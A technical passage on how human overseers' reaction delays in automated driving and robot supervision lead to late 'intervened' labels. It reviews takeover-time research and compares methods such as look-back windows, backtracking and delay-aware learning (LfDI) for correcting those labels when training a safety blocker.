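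Suppose the overseers' delays follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 second and a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. The average delay is within the 1.13-second limit, but 33% of the labels come too late because the limit is only 0.44 standard deviations above the mean.

### What the delay consists of

The overseer first has to notice that something is wrong and judge whether it is dangerous. Often they wait to see whether the system will recover by itself. They then have to move a hand or foot, and the machine takes time to respond.

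Researchers seldom measure these parts separately. Most of the evidence comes from comparing situations in which one part is longer, shorter or missing. The largest collection of such comparisons is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. All but five of the experiments used simulators. Takeover time ran from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

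The experiments yielded 520 average times, from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In one experiment near the lower end, people only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. They had almost nothing to judge and no reason to wait. The longest average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Comparisons within the same experiment show what lengthens or shortens the delay.

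| Change in conditions | Effect on the average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| A visual task with free hands | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A request by sound or vibration instead of a visual one only | −1.41 s |

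The effects of closed eyes and of the kind of request are each supported by five or fewer experiments. The effect of available time is better supported and matters most for intervention labels. Drivers who have time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their position. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in non-urgent ones. Takeover time therefore depends partly on the situation, and a figure measured in one situation can't simply be used in another.

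Takeover times vary widely when there is no emergency. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, examined non-emergency handovers, such as a planned exit from a highway. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, and were asked to take over, in some runs while busy with another task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The researchers advised designing for this range and not for the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The same advice applies to labels, because the slow responses are the ones that come after the point of no return. Zhang and colleagues' collection also suggests that longer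 average times come with a wider spread (the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82).

### Noticing and judging: the closing gap

Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, found that drivers don't have the fixed reaction time that would make label delay easy to correct. They analysed recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in ordinary manual driving, in which a car, truck or bus closed on the vehicle ahead. Like Wang and Zhou, they measured urgency by looming (closing speed over gap).

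Some drivers had been looking away, and looming was already at 0.2 per second or more when they looked up. They braked 0.42 seconds later on average, and within one second in 141 of 142 cases. They tended to brake sooner when the situation was more urgent.

Another 122 drivers were watching the road while the looming built up. Two thirds of them braked within a second after looming passed 0.2 per second, 20 braked before that point, and 22 braked more than a second after it. The brake lights of the vehicle ahead were a poor point from which to time the response. When they came on while the driver was watching, the driver usually braked more than a second later, and sometimes five or six seconds later. In many of the cases with the longest delays, the traffic had misled the driver, for example when a car signalled to leave the motorway and then stopped in its lane.

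Markkula and colleagues explain this with a model in which drivers brake once accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. The 2024 model treats drivers who distrust the automation in much the same way. When looming is weak, evidence builds slowly, so small differences between drivers or moments produce large differences in timing. Other cues, such as a turn signal, add evidence for or against braking.

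The recordings include only crashes and near-crashes, so they leave out drivers who braked early enough to avoid both. This probably makes drivers seem to brake somewhat later than they do. However, a timing rule derived from these recordings also explained 73% of the variation between average braking times in simulator experiments, which don't have this bias. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* likewise found that models based on looming described drivers better than models with a basic reaction time.

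In the braking example, looming is 20/60, or 0.33 per second, when the obstacle comes into view. A manual driver who looked up at that moment might brake after about 0.4 seconds, which would put the label at 52 metres. The judging part of the delay should also be short here, because the impact is only 3 seconds away and the hurried choices that Zhang and colleagues observed in their driving simulator were simple. A mean delay of a full second is plausible only because an overseer has something else to wait for.

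### Waiting to see whether the system recovers

A manual driver knows that the car will not brake by itself, but an overseer expects it to. In *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues compared the two cases in a simulator. The car travelled at 100 km/h behind another vehicle, which then braked. Drivers had either ordinary cruise control, which only holds the speed, or adaptive cruise control, which should have slowed the car but silently failed. They braked significantly later with adaptive cruise control.

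One of the models tested in the study turns this waiting into a formula. Evidence *A* starts at zero and grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × (actual looming − expected looming),

and the driver brakes when *A* reaches 1. (The full model also has terms for random noise and for other evidence.) A manual driver expects no looming. The overseer expects the looming that a working system would produce, and reacts only to the excess.

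Under the formula, a driver approaching a stopped obstacle brakes when the expected gap is 1.45 times the actual one, if *k* = 2.7, the value the researchers took from earlier experiments with manual driving. In the braking example, a manual driver compares the shrinking gap with the original 60 metres and brakes after 0.93 seconds, at 41 metres. An overseer who expects the car to brake at 6 metres per second squared sees a smaller difference and brakes only after 1.85 seconds, at 23 metres, which is far past the point of no return.

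The second figure is probably too long, because the participants braked earlier than the model predicted from these starting values. The study is better evidence that drivers wait than of how long they wait. It also doesn't settle the cause, because a second model, in which supervising makes the driver less alert and lowers *k*, fitted the braking times well too. Fatigue and trust may therefore change this part of the delay over a shift.

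### Failures without a warning

In most of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, the driver received a request to take over. An overseer gets no such request from a system that doesn't recognise its own mistakes, so the label delay includes the time before the overseer notices anything. Studies with a request measure the delay only from when the alarm sounds. The request also removes most of the time spent judging and waiting, since the driver no longer has to wonder whether the system will cope.

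Within the same experiment, drivers reacted 0.58 seconds faster with a request than without one. Across all experiments, the average reaction time was shorter without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds), probably because the experiments without requests mostly had drivers who were supposed to be watching the road, while many of the others gave drivers something else to do. The comparison within experiments is more trustworthy, but 0.58 seconds may be too low, because participants without a request could still expect something to happen, and the averages usually leave out people who never reacted.

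Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, examined failures without any alert more closely. Twenty people supervised a simulated car that drove round a bend at 8 metres per second, with their hands resting on the wheel. At some point the steering went slightly wrong, and without help the car would have left the lane after a time that varied between trials, from 2.2 to 19.5 seconds. The average response followed a straight line:

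time left at takeover = 0.33 s + 0.36 × time available.

For every extra second available, people took 0.64 seconds longer to take over, adding just 0.36 seconds to their safety margin. Their timing also varied more as the available time increased. About 61% of the variation was within the same person and 35% between people, so using a separate average delay for each overseer would leave most of it unexplained.

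Mole and colleagues also used a point of no return, counting a takeover as too late if less than half a second remained before the car crossed the edge of the lane. The smallest margin from which anyone stayed in the lane was 0.46 seconds, though some people left it from larger margins. For failures that allowed 2 seconds, their model predicted that 1.3% of takeovers would be too late, or 4.4% if the driver was also listening for certain letters in a stream of speech.

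These low figures describe a best case, because the road was empty, the participants looked straight ahead, and something went wrong in every one of their 192 trials. A person seeing a first failure might be a second slower, judging by the difference between first and second takeovers in the meta-analysis. The model predicted that, with that extra second of delay, the car would leave the lane in more than 75% of failures in which the automation stopped steering on two typical British bends.

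### Moving and the machine's lag

Moving a foot that is already near the pedal adds little delay. In Markkula and colleagues' recordings, braking began within half a second of the driver's first visible reaction in 92% of cases. Having to put something down first adds more delay, as the effect of holding a device shows.

The machine's part of the delay is easy to overlook because the intervention looks complete in the log once the driver has pressed the pedal. Wang and Zhou modelled the car's response to braking with a lag of 0.3 seconds. In their takeovers with braking, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the assistance had switched off, while the braking took effect. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five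 seconds before it.

In the braking example, if the brakes build up with a lag of 0.3 seconds on top of the blocker's own 0.2 seconds, the car needs nearly 6 metres more to stop. The longest useful delay falls from 1.13 to 0.85 seconds, and the share of late labels rises from 33% to about 70%. Engineers should measure this lag on the actual vehicle, loaded as it will be in use, before they decide which labels are too late.

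Recent models are designed to track several parts of a driver's response at once. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a driver who misjudges distances, dislikes strong looming (the rapid visual growth of an approaching object) and acts after a delay. The model re-estimates the strength of each tendency from the real driver's steering and pedal use. In a test with 41 people, it anticipated hazardous takeovers earlier than versions with fixed values. This suggests that the parts of the delay change within seconds, but the model covers only the time after the handover, so it can't show how long the driver took to notice the danger.

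### What late labels teach a blocker

In the braking example with its original numbers, the log has ten entries per second, and the car moves 2 metres between entries. An overseer with a delay of 1.3 seconds produces thirteen training entries labelled "did not intervene", at gaps from 60 down to 36 metres, followed by one labelled "intervened" at 34 metres.

This record contains two errors. First, every state from which a blocker could still have stopped the car is labelled safe. Driving on at 60 metres is not yet fatal, so a blocker could let that action through. But it has to step in by the 38-metre entry at the latest, so the safe label there is wrong. Second, the only state labelled dangerous is one in which the blocker can no longer prevent the collision.

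The overseer in this example prevents the collision. Ignoring brake lag, the car needs 33.3 metres to stop and has 34. If a blocker acts at the same moment, the car travels 4 metres during the blocker's own lag and hits the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second. If a blocker reproduced the overseers' delays perfectly, 33% of approaches would end in a collision, compared with 13% under the overseers.

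A real blocker learns from many approaches, and its score again tends towards the share of similar entries labelled "intervened". Braking slows the car, so the entries at 20 metres per second come only from approaches in which nobody has braked yet. If a training program labels only the moment of intervention, the delays in the example produce these scores.

| Time since the obstacle came into view | Gap | Score | Can the blocker still stop the car? |
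|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 50 m | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.8 s | 44 m | 0.16 | Yes |
| 1.0 s | 40 m | 0.26 | Yes |
| 1.1 s | 38 m | 0.32 | Yes, just |
| 1.2 s | 36 m | 0.37 | No |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | 0.52 | No |

With a threshold of 0.5, this blocker does nothing until the gap is 30 metres. Braking then reduces the speed of the impact from 20 to 9.4 metres per second, but doesn't prevent the collision. A threshold of 0.3 would stop the car less than a metre from the obstacle. Lower thresholds give a larger margin but cause needless blocks elsewhere. The alternative is to correct the labels, for instance with a look-back window that marks earlier states as unsafe.

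### Why slow hazards are more forgiving

At half the speed, the car in the example takes 6 seconds to cover the 60 metres and needs 8.3 metres to stop. The longest useful delay rises from 1.13 to 4.97 seconds. If the overseers' delays stayed the same, almost every label would pass the test.

People take longer to intervene when they have more time. The linear relationship that Mole and colleagues found gives a rough estimate of this effect, although it describes steering. At 20 metres per second, the overseer has 3 seconds available and would take over, on average, with 1.4 seconds left. The blocker needs 1.9 seconds, so the average label would be too late. At 10 metres per second, the overseer has 6 seconds and would take over with 2.5 seconds left, while the blocker needs only 1.0 second. The slower car keeps a good margin even though the overseer takes more than twice as long.

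Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, trained a program to predict when a robot handling objects would fail, then halt it and ask a person for help. They note that halting works only because the tasks involve low speeds, and they list human reaction delay among the limits of relying on a watching expert. In the method they build on, the expert steps in after judging that the robot has reached a "point of no return", where it will fail unless someone helps. Overseers given this instruction will wait on purpose. The wait does little harm when a robot is about to drop a block on a table, but it would produce poor labels for a task in which the last second matters.

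The time a person has to intervene depends on distance as well as speed. A gripper closing at 2 centimetres per second reaches a finger 1 centimetre away in half a second, which is less than the delay in almost any of the experiments above.

### Estimating the delay on one's own system

Liu, Engström and Markkula point out in *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data* that measuring a response time requires the onset of both the stimulus and the response. The log usually contains the response onset, as the first movement of a pedal or the steering wheel. The stimulus onset is harder to find, and there are two practical ways to get it.

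One way to measure the delay is to stage hazards. A team can pull a foam car into the lane on a closed track, or inject a steering fault in a simulator, and record exactly when the danger became visible. The overseers should not know when a hazard is coming. Only a person's first encounter is a real surprise, so the team should analyse it separately from later ones. The hazards should also vary in how much time they leave to react, because the delay depends on that time.

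The measurement should include trials in which the overseer reacted too late or never. In the braking example, 33% of the labels are late, but discarding the 13% of approaches that end in a collision would lower that figure to 23%. If a trial ends before the overseer reacts, the delay is at least as long as the trial, and statistical methods for censored data can use that information. Mole and colleagues used such methods for trials that ended before the driver took over.

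The other way is hindsight marking, in which reviewers watch replays of real interventions and mark the first moment at which an attentive person could have recognised the danger. This uses existing data and covers hazards that nobody would think of staging. But reviewers know something is about to happen, so they will tend to mark the danger too early, which makes the overseer look slower than they were. Mixing in uneventful clips, stopping each clip before the intervention, and asking reviewers whether they would intervene at that point all help to reduce this bias.

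Danger often builds up gradually, so reviewers should mark the earliest and latest moments at which it could plausibly have begun. Two reviewers should mark each clip independently. A fixed physical criterion, such as looming above 0.2 per second, is more consistent than human judgement, but it works only for hazards that the sensors recorded. Both approaches miss dangers where no overseer intervened, unless someone also reviews a sample of the driving without interventions.

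The result should be a distribution of delays for each kind of hazard, and the share of labels that came after the point of no return. With few trials, this share is very uncertain. If 10 of 30 staged hazards produce late labels, the true share could plausibly be between 19% and 51%.

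## Correcting labels for delay

Engineers who have measured their overseers' delay can correct for it by marking earlier entries in the log as unsafe. Deciding which entries to mark is hard because delays vary and the log records only when the overseer acted. Researchers have tried methods ranging from a fixed rule to a learned model of the overseer. Most of them wanted to train a policy, so their results measure how well a car or robot performs after training. The same labelling rules can be used to train a blocker, but those results are only a rough guide to how well it would work.

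### A fixed look-back window

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, trained a car one tenth of normal size to drive round an indoor course. A human overseer took over when the car was about to hit something or steered jerkily. The labelling rule, which the team had first proposed in *Learning from Interventions*, sorts the recorded state-action pairs into three sets:

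- *good enough*: what the car did on its own, except for the last stretch before a takeover
- *bad*: that last stretch
- *intervention*: what the human did after taking over

The sets then become constraints on a score function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which should be high for undesirable actions. With a threshold *B*, the constraints are

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B* for good-enough pairs,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B* for bad pairs,

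*Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>human</sub>) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) for every other action *a*′ in the intervention set.

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. For example, a bad pair adds max(0, *B* − *Q*) to the loss, which is zero once its score *Q* reaches the threshold *B*. The first two constraints are enough to build a blocker, since they produce a score and a threshold. The third trains the policy. The car always takes the lowest-scoring action, so it learns to copy the human's recoveries.

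Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. They chose 15 because the car planned 15 steps ahead. At every step it compared 64 paths of that length and carried out the first step of the best one. When the car ended up in a bad state, that state had typically been part of its plan for 15 steps, so the poor choices went back about that far. The window also covered the overseer's reaction time, which was usually much shorter. Reaction time would matter more for a system with a short planning horizon and a slow overseer.

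On a right turn, the car trained with Expert Intervention Learning stopped colliding after 1,120 recorded steps, 311 of them under human control. A car trained only to copy demonstrations still collided after 1,680. With HG-DAgger, which learns only from the human's actions during takeovers, the car needed 560 steps, 223 of them under human control, but it learned to weave. Its steering scored 0.0217 on the team's measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human.

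The window made the real car drive more smoothly but not learn faster. The overseer had trained to intervene very consistently, and the method did less well with an inconsistent simulated overseer. Spencer and colleagues say that a badly chosen window makes the method behave more like HG-DAgger, but they give no results for other window lengths.

### When the window is too short or too long

The car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a hidden obstacle shows why the window's length matters. The obstacle comes into view when it is 60 metres away, and the blocker must act by the entry at 38 metres. An overseer with a delay of 1.3 seconds intervenes at 34 metres. A window of 0.1 seconds also labels the entry at 36 metres unsafe, but the entry at 38 metres is still labelled safe, so the unsafe label starts too late.

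A 3-second window marks 30 earlier entries, back to 94 metres. In the first 17, the obstacle is still behind the bend, and the car is approaching the bend at normal speed. Those labels train the blocker to treat approaching a bend as unsafe.

The damage also depends on how many of the logged bends hide an obstacle, which the table assumes is one in four. As before, the overseers' delays average 1.0 second with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, and the blocker's score equals the share of similar entries marked unsafe.

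| Gap | No window | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m, obstacle hidden | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 60 m | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 50 m | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 44 m | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 38 m | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the blocker trained with the 0.1-second window acts at 38 metres and stops the car less than a metre from the obstacle. With the 0.4-second window, it acts at 48 metres and stops the car more than 10 metres away. With the 3-second window and a threshold of 0.2, it would stop the car before every bend, including the three in four with nothing behind them. If engineers added staged hazards to the log until half the bends hid an obstacle, the score before each bend would rise to 0.5.

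Even the 0.1-second window helps, although it leaves many late labels uncorrected. The score depends on the share of unsafe labels, so a correction can improve it without fixing every late label.

A window that suits one speed may be useless at another. At 10 metres per second, most interventions already come early enough for the blocker, so a window would mostly add needless blocks.

### Rewriting the actions before a takeover

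A look-back window changes the labels but not the recorded actions, so the log still contains no example of a timely correction. In *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) create artificial examples using a method called backtracking. They assume that the car's action *M* steps before the takeover was still right, and replace the actions after that with a gradual transition to what the overseer did.

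Suppose the car drifts out of its lane with the wheel straight, and the overseer takes over by turning it halfway. With *M* = 5 and even steps, the four actions in between become turns of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. For a blocker, each step could supply two examples, with the original action labelled unsafe and the rewritten one labelled safe. This seems reasonable for steering, where a small early correction can replace a large late one. It is riskier for braking, because gentle braking may not be enough to prevent a collision.

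Bi and colleagues also split the policy into two levels. The upper level learns from the logged states to predict where the car should be *k* steps later, and the lower level picks an action to get there. An overseer who corrects a drift late still brings the car back into its lane, so the car's position a second or so later is much the same as after a prompt correction. The delay therefore affects the goal less than it affects the steering.

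The policy still learns to react late if *k* is small, but a large *k* makes it hard for the lower level to determine how to reach the goal. Of the values tested in a simulated town (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps), 5 steps, or 1.25 seconds, gave the best results. Backtracking and the two-level policy each let the car drive further without intervention, and it drove furthest with both. A test on a small physical truck among pedestrians used only backtracking.

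The idea of a shared goal fails when the delay changes the outcome. For example, a car that brakes too late ends up in a different place from one that brakes in time.

### Leaving doubtful entries out

Engineers who don't know whether an entry was dangerous can also leave it out of the training data. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) does this in Sirius, a system in which an operator watches a robot arm and takes over when necessary. Sirius sorts recorded steps into four classes: human demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, human interventions, and the 15 robot actions before each intervention. It leaves the last class out of training. The operator took about 2 seconds to react on average, and the robot performed roughly 15 actions in that time, the same number that Spencer and colleagues had chosen for a different reason.

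The robot learns by copying recorded actions, each with a weight that depends on its class *c*:

*w*(*c*) = desired share of *c* / actual share of *c*.

Liu and colleagues set the desired share to one half for interventions and to zero for pre-intervention steps. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot actions make up the rest. Suppose a log contains 10% demonstrations, 70% ordinary robot actions, 15% interventions and 5% pre-intervention steps. Each intervention step then gets a weight of 3.3, each demonstration step 1, each ordinary robot step 0.57 and each pre-intervention step 0.

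When the team treated the pre-intervention steps as ordinary robot actions, the success rate fell in both simulated tasks, fitting a nut and hanging up a tool. This suggests that those steps contain actions the robot shouldn't copy. It gives little evidence about how long the pre-intervention window should be, because the window's length is based on the average reaction time. If delays are roughly symmetric around the average, the first mistake lies outside the window in about half the interventions. Only one operator supervised each task, and others might react faster or slower.

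A blocker needs examples of danger that it can still prevent. If engineers leave out every step before an intervention, the only unsafe examples may come from after the point of no return. Leaving steps out works better when combined with a short window of unsafe labels.

### Spreading one intervention over several moments

A window has a hard edge, although nobody knows exactly when the danger began. Knox and Stone, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method in which a person trains a program by rewarding or punishing what it does. The person's response always comes a little late, and meanwhile the program may have taken several more actions. TAMER can divide the credit among recent actions according to a distribution of delays. For feedback at time *t*<sub>f</sub>, an action that lasted from *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>2</sub> receives

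credit = P(*t*<sub>f</sub> − *t*<sub>2</sub> ≤ delay ≤ *t*<sub>f</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>).

If the overseer in the braking example intervenes at 1.3 seconds, the entry one second earlier, at 54 metres, receives the most credit, about 13%, while the entry at 38 metres receives only 0.4%. This weighting suits feedback on a single action, such as a bad move in a game. It suits braking less well, because an obstacle that the overseer could have noticed at 54 metres is still there at 38, and continuing to drive towards it is worse.

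For a danger that persists, a small change to the rule works better. Each entry at time *t* gets a label between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the danger was already recognisable:

*y*(*t*) = P(delay ≥ *t*<sub>intervention</sub> − *t*).

This gives labels of almost 1 at 38 metres, 0.75 at 50 metres, 0.50 at 54 metres and 0.16 at 60 metres. At 66 metres, where the obstacle is still hidden, the label is 0.02. The cross-entropy loss works with fractional labels unmodified, and engineers can set the label to zero wherever they know that the hazard was not yet visible. The accuracy of the labels depends on the delay distribution, which should come from the same kind of hazard at a similar speed.

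### Preferences over predicted states

Once the overseer takes over, the log no longer shows where the system would have gone. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a short-term model to predict this path. The model calculates the next ten steps, or one second, assuming the system keeps repeating its current action. The overseer sees the predicted path on the screen and takes over if it leads to a crash or off the road. This should also shorten the delay, since the overseer doesn't have to imagine where the car is heading.

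When the overseer replaces the system's action *a*<sub>n</sub> with *a*<sub>h</sub>, the method assumes that *a*<sub>h</sub> would also be better in the first *L* predicted states. It trains the policy *π* on each of these preferences with the loss

loss = −log *σ*(*β* log *π*(*a*<sub>h</sub> | *s*) − *β* log *π*(*a*<sub>n</sub> | *s*)),

where *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* was 0.1. The loss falls as the policy makes the overseer's action more likely relative to its own. A second term trains the policy to copy the overseer's actions in the states where they occurred.

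The length *L* raises the same problem as a look-back window. If it is small, the training data contain few of the dangerous states that the system would reach by itself, but as it grows, the assumption about *a*<sub>h</sub> becomes doubtful, because a turn that avoids a car now may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the overseer's performance and the policy's. As *L* grows, one part of the bound shrinks because the training states become more like those the policy visits, while another part grows because the assumed preferences become less accurate. In simulated driving, results improved as *L* rose from 2 to 4 steps and then got worse. The team used 4 steps for driving and wiping a table, and 6 for fitting a nut.

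With real people supervising a simulated car, the method reached a success rate of 76% after 10,000 steps, 29% of them under human control. HG-DAgger was not in this comparison, but the best of the other methods reached 46%, and Expert Intervention Learning only 1%. Expert Intervention Learning did much better in Spencer and colleagues' tests, so the window may have suited this task badly. The prediction did not have to be very accurate. In runs with an artificial overseer, a simple model that treated all other vehicles as stationary gave 78% success, compared with 81% for the full simulator. All the tests were simulations, and the method assumes that the overseer always knows the right correction.

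One second of prediction would be too short for the braking example. At 20 metres per second, the predicted path reaches the obstacle only when the car is 20 metres away, which is too close to stop. If the overseer needs one second to respond and the blocker's limit is 37.3 metres, the predicted path should reach the obstacle when the car is about 57 metres away, which requires a prediction of 2.9 seconds. Predicted states also can't replace a look-back window, because they add unsafe examples after the intervention, and a blocker trained on late labels mainly lacks unsafe examples from before it.

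### Learning from how late each intervention was

All these rules treat prompt and very late interventions alike. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) introduces Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), in which the overseer reports how late each intervention was. LfDI uses these reports to learn a cost function *c*(*s*, *a*), which is higher for worse actions. With a threshold, this function could serve as a blocker, although the paper uses it only to train policies.

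#### The model of the overseer

The method assumes that the overseer has a sense of how bad each action is, which the team writes as a cost *c\**(*s*, *a*). The overseer adds up these costs over the last *w* steps and intervenes when

*c\**(*s*<sub>t−w</sub>, *a*<sub>t−w</sub>) + … + *c\**(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) > *α*.

Here *α* is the intervention threshold. For example, if a car drifts out of its lane and the costs of successive steps are 1, 2, 3 and so on, an attentive overseer with a threshold of 10 intervenes at the fifth step, when the total cost reaches 15. A distracted overseer with a threshold of 30 intervenes at the eighth, when the total reaches 36. A single terrible action can exceed either threshold immediately.

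The model fits the finding by Teegavarapu and colleagues that robot operators reacted more to a lack of progress than to single bad actions. It also fits what the team saw while collecting data, when overseers sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover.

#### Four ratings

People are poor at estimating delays in seconds, so the overseer rates each intervention on a four-level scale, whose levels serve as the values of *α*.

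| Rating | Situation at the intervention |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a small deviation or slight slowdown |
| 2 | A significant mistake that will cause a crash within 10 steps, a substantial slowdown, or a clearly missed opportunity |
| 3 | A critical state that will end the drive unless someone intervenes immediately |
| 4 | The car has already crashed, or the overseer can no longer prevent the end of the drive |

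The overseer can give the ratings after the drives, so they don't add to the workload during supervision. But the ratings are based on what a human could still prevent. In the braking example, an intervention at 34 metres should be rated 3 because the overseer can just stop the car in time, although that is already too late for the blocker.

#### Ranking segments

LfDI cuts the log into segments of *w* steps and compares them in pairs. If an overseer with threshold *α*<sub>i</sub> intervened at the end of a segment, the segment's total cost must have been above *α*<sub>i</sub>. If an overseer with threshold *α*<sub>j</sub> watched a segment without intervening, its total cost must have been at or below *α*<sub>j</sub>. So when *α*<sub>i</sub> is at least as large as *α*<sub>j</sub>, the segment with the intervention had the higher total cost.

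If *α*<sub>i</sub> is smaller, the method yields no conclusion. If an attentive overseer intervened at level 1 on one drive, and a distracted overseer with a threshold of 3 did nothing on another, the second drive may have been just as bad. The label "did not intervene" is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from an attentive overseer, but a fixed window treats all such labels outside the window the same.

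The method then trains the cost function to reproduce the ranking. If *C*<sub>i</sub> and *C*<sub>j</sub> are the total learned costs of two segments, the predicted probability that the first is worse is

P = e<sup>*C*<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*C*<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>*C*<sub>j</sub></sup>),

and the loss is −ln P if the first really is the worse one. With totals of 3 and 1, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With the totals reversed, the loss is 2.13.

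The ranking applies to whole segments, but training on it can raise the cost of some steps in a long window without raising the cost of all of them. Keeping to the lane at a steady speed occurs in segments with and without interventions, so giving it a high cost wouldn't help tell them apart. Closing fast on another car occurs mostly before interventions, so training raises its cost.

#### Fixing the scale of the costs

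The ranking alone leaves too much open, so a second loss uses the states in which the human was driving. It adds a random disturbance *ε* to the human's action *a\** and trains the cost function to return the size of the disturbance:

loss = (*c*(*s*, *a\** + *ε*) − |*ε*|)².

The undisturbed human action should therefore have a cost of about zero. Finally, the policy learns to choose low-cost actions in all recorded states and to copy the human where the human was driving.

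#### Results

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human overseers in three driving simulations. The table gives the share of drives that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
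| Human comparisons of segments | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Disturbed human actions only | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

On the highway, the LfDI car also travelled almost twice as far as the HG-DAgger car, at a slightly lower speed. The Expert Intervention Learning car drove fastest and never finished. When overseers intervene late, many dangerous states fall outside a short window before the intervention, and the method treats them as good. The team tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did marking everything outside the 5-step window as good. The version in the table counts only states more than 30 steps before an intervention as good. A window between 5 and 30 steps might have done better.

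The highway result also benefited from extra drives without an overseer, in which every crash automatically received a rating of 4. Without these drives, the rate was 0.50, still well below that of the other methods. Removing the loss for disturbed human actions raised it to 0.99, even with five cost functions instead of one. The ranking and the disturbed actions each performed badly alone, so the improvement comes from combining them.

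The ratings matter a good deal. The team gave the overseer a target threshold during each drive, and when one test used this target as the label instead of the overseer's rating, the highway rate rose to 0.58. This is encouraging for anyone who can get only rough ratings, but engineers cannot apply the method as it stands to an old log unless someone rates the interventions.

At the intersection, LfDI's rate was only 0.04 to 0.06 below those of the other methods, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 for each method, and it completed the task no more often than HG-DAgger. One reason for the small gain may be that other vehicles in this simulation sometimes crash into each other and block the road. The highway runs also had more than 2,200 interventions to learn from, about twice as many as either of the other tests.

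A further experiment tested the effect of delay itself on a simulated humanoid robot. People can't easily control the robot, so a program decided when to intervene and a trained policy supplied the corrections. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger's failure figure rose from 2.14 for low-delay interventions to 4.33 for average ones and 6.69 for high-delay ones. (The paper doesn't give the unit.) LfDI reduced the high-delay figure to 3.99, which reverses more than half of the increase but is still worse than HG-DAgger's low-delay figure.

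Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, also found that a fixed delay in simulated interventions harmed a policy that learned only from penalties, even though a critic can spread such penalties to earlier steps. A method that also used the original policy still performed well with the delay.

### Choosing the window

LfDI makes sense for teams that can collect ratings and many interventions. Others will probably start with a fixed window and can choose its length from the measured delays.

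1. **Group the interventions by hazard and speed.** Stopped vehicles at 20 metres per second and at 10 metres per second belong in different groups.

2. **Find the shortest useful window.** It should reach back to the blocker's point of no return for most interventions, say 95%. In the braking example, 95% of delays are below 1.49 seconds, and the longest useful delay is 1.13 seconds. The window must be at least 0.36 seconds long.

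3. **Find the longest harmless window.** It should seldom reach back to a time before anyone could have recognised the danger. Since 95% of delays are longer than 0.51 seconds, this is the upper limit. A window of 0.4 seconds satisfies both conditions.

4. **Check that the limits are compatible.** If the brakes build up gradually, with a lag of 0.3 seconds, they already slow the car a little during that lag. The longest useful delay therefore falls by slightly less than 0.3 seconds, to 0.85 seconds. The minimum window rises to more than 0.6 seconds, which is above the upper limit. No single window then fits. If the log shows when each hazard came into view, engineers can use the longer window and cut it off at that moment. Otherwise they can form narrower groups or use the fractional labels described above.

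5. **Leave uncertain entries out.** Entries before the window, but after the hazard may have become recognisable, need no label. Without their "safe" labels the blocker will tend to act earlier, so the log should also contain approaches in which the system handled the hazard by itself.

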